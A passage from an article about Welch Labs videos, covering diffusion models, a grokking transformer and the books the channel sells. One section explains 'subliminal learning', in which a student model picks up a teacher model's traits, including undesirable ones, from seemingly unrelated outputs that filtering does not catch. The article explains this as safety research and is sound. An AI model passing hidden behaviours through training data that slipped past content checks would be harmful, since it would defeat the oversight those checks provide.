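After training, the network gives an arrow at every point of the graph, pointing back toward where points there probably came from. It also needs as input how far the walk has gone. Early in the walk, the arrows follow the spiral's fine structure, and late in the walk they all point to its middle. When the walk is played in reverse, the arrows change surprisingly suddenly, at around 40% of the full time. To make a new image, the program starts at a random point, takes a small step along the arrow, adds a little fresh noise and repeats.

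The fresh noise improves the picture, though one might expect the opposite. When Welch left it out, his points crowded into the middle of the spiral and ended up along one inside edge, and Stable Diffusion 2, a real image model, drew a small blurry tree instead of a sharp one. He says this happens because the arrows point to the average of all the images a point could have come from, and an average of many images is blurry. He admits that the comparison is imperfect, since his points still ended up on the spiral.

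Chenyang Yuan, whose software Welch used for many of the animations, suggested a more specific cause, which Welch included in the notes. The network is trained to handle a certain amount of noise at each stage. If the program doesn't add any, the image has less noise than that, so the network removes too much and the image drifts toward the average. Yuan's explanation fits what Welch shows next. A later method called DDIM adds no fresh noise but resizes the steps, and it produces sharp images in fewer steps from the same trained network.

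The last part brings in the prompt. The obvious approach is to give the network the text as an extra input, but when Welch asked Stable Diffusion for a tree in a desert this way, he got a desert and a shadow with no tree. The remedy is to run the network twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without, and exaggerate the difference:

guided arrow = f(x, t) + α[f(x, t, prompt) − f(x, t)]

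Here x is the current image, t is the time and α sets the strength. If the arrow is (1, 0) without the prompt and (1, 0.5) with it, the prompt added the 0.5. Setting α to 3 gives (1, 1.5), which points much further in the prompt's direction, while setting it to 1 leaves the arrow at (1, 0.5). In Welch's test, a tiny tree appeared at an α of about 2 and grew as he increased it. WAN 2.1, a video model, replaces the run without a prompt with a run on a list of unwanted features, including extra fingers and people walking backwards.

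### A network that does clock arithmetic

Welch Labs' *The most complex model we actually understand* (20 December 2025) is about a small transformer that adds numbers as if on a clock with 113 hours. On an ordinary 12-hour clock, five hours after 10 o'clock is 3 o'clock. Researchers at OpenAI had found by accident that such a network can memorize its training examples, keep failing on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly get those right too, a behavior they called grokking.

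Neel Nanda and colleagues later worked out what the network had learned. It places each number at an angle around a circle, so that adding numbers becomes adding angles, and it uses an identity from school trigonometry:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

The right-hand side requires multiplication, but most of what a network computes is weighted addition. Nanda's group thought the multiplication happened in simple units that let positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero. Welch ran experiments and found more evidence that it happened earlier, in the attention layer, where a transformer combines information from different positions in its input. He reported this small piece of his own research in the video's technical notes, so few viewers will have seen it.

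Welch spoke with Nanda while making the video, and also with Emmanuel Ameisen and Wes Gurnee about their study of a much larger model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku. He notes under the video that he couldn't reach the OpenAI team to check the story of the accident.

### AI safety and regulation

Welch Labs' *These Numbers Can Make AI Dangerous [Subliminal Learning]* (2025), dated 4 September, covers the discovery of a safety problem in training one model on another's output. The "student" model can pick up a trait from its "teacher" even when the output, such as lists of numbers, seems unrelated to that trait, so filtering the output for bad content may not be enough. The effect depends on the two models having started from the same weights.

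A little algebra shows why. Suppose the teacher's weights have moved by a small amount Δ from the shared starting point. If J is the table of how each output responds to each weight, the teacher's outputs have moved by JΔ. One training step toward those outputs moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. Multiplying this by the teacher's own change gives the overlap between the two movements:

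Δᵀ(ηJᵀJΔ) = η|JΔ|²

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's direction, whatever the outputs are about. If the teacher's change included an undesirable behavior, the student may acquire some of it.

Explaining such a result doesn't commit Welch to a view on how dangerous AI is or what governments should do. He did raise regulation with SuperDataScience in 2021, but in relation to false information in politics, not the risks of AI itself. He had grown up expecting the internet to make the world more transparent, and by 2020 it seemed to him to be doing the opposite. He wondered, without reaching an answer, whether the solution was a new technology for verifying facts or a change of policy, and asked, "Do we need more regulation or something?"

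### Books and plans for education

Welch Labs now sells books and posters, takes sponsorship from the online course company Brilliant, and has paying supporters on Patreon. Welch thanked 18 of them by name under the scaling video and more than 120 under the December 2025 one.

The printed *Imaginary Numbers are Real* costs $65 and has 204 pages, 15 chapters and 128 color figures, according to the Welch Labs shop. As of November 2025, the shop shipped it only within the United States. The first 13 chapters are a corrected and expanded version of the 2016 workbook. The last two are on Euler's formula and Schrödinger's equation, which Welch has also covered in videos since 2024. A digital edition costs $20. Welch said in June 2025 that the printed book had "sold pretty well".

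He was also working on a book about AI then, due in December, and he nearly met that date. The December video has a segment about the new book, and Welch Labs offered an immediate free ebook to anyone who ordered a copy from a January 2026 print run. The ebook's web address suggests that its title is *The Welch Labs Illustrated Guide to AI*.

Welch told The Aperiodical that he wanted to "make a dent in education", and that he first needed to make Welch Labs a good enough business to keep doing full time. Once he has built up a body of books, he would like to try writing a curriculum or find some other formal role in the school system. He expects YouTube to stay at the center of the business for a long time.

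By June 2026, Welch Labs had also covered Yann LeCun's case against today's language models. Welch had recommended a talk by LeCun to viewers of his first series. LeCun's alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture, learns by predicting a summary of the missing part of its input rather than every missing pixel or word.
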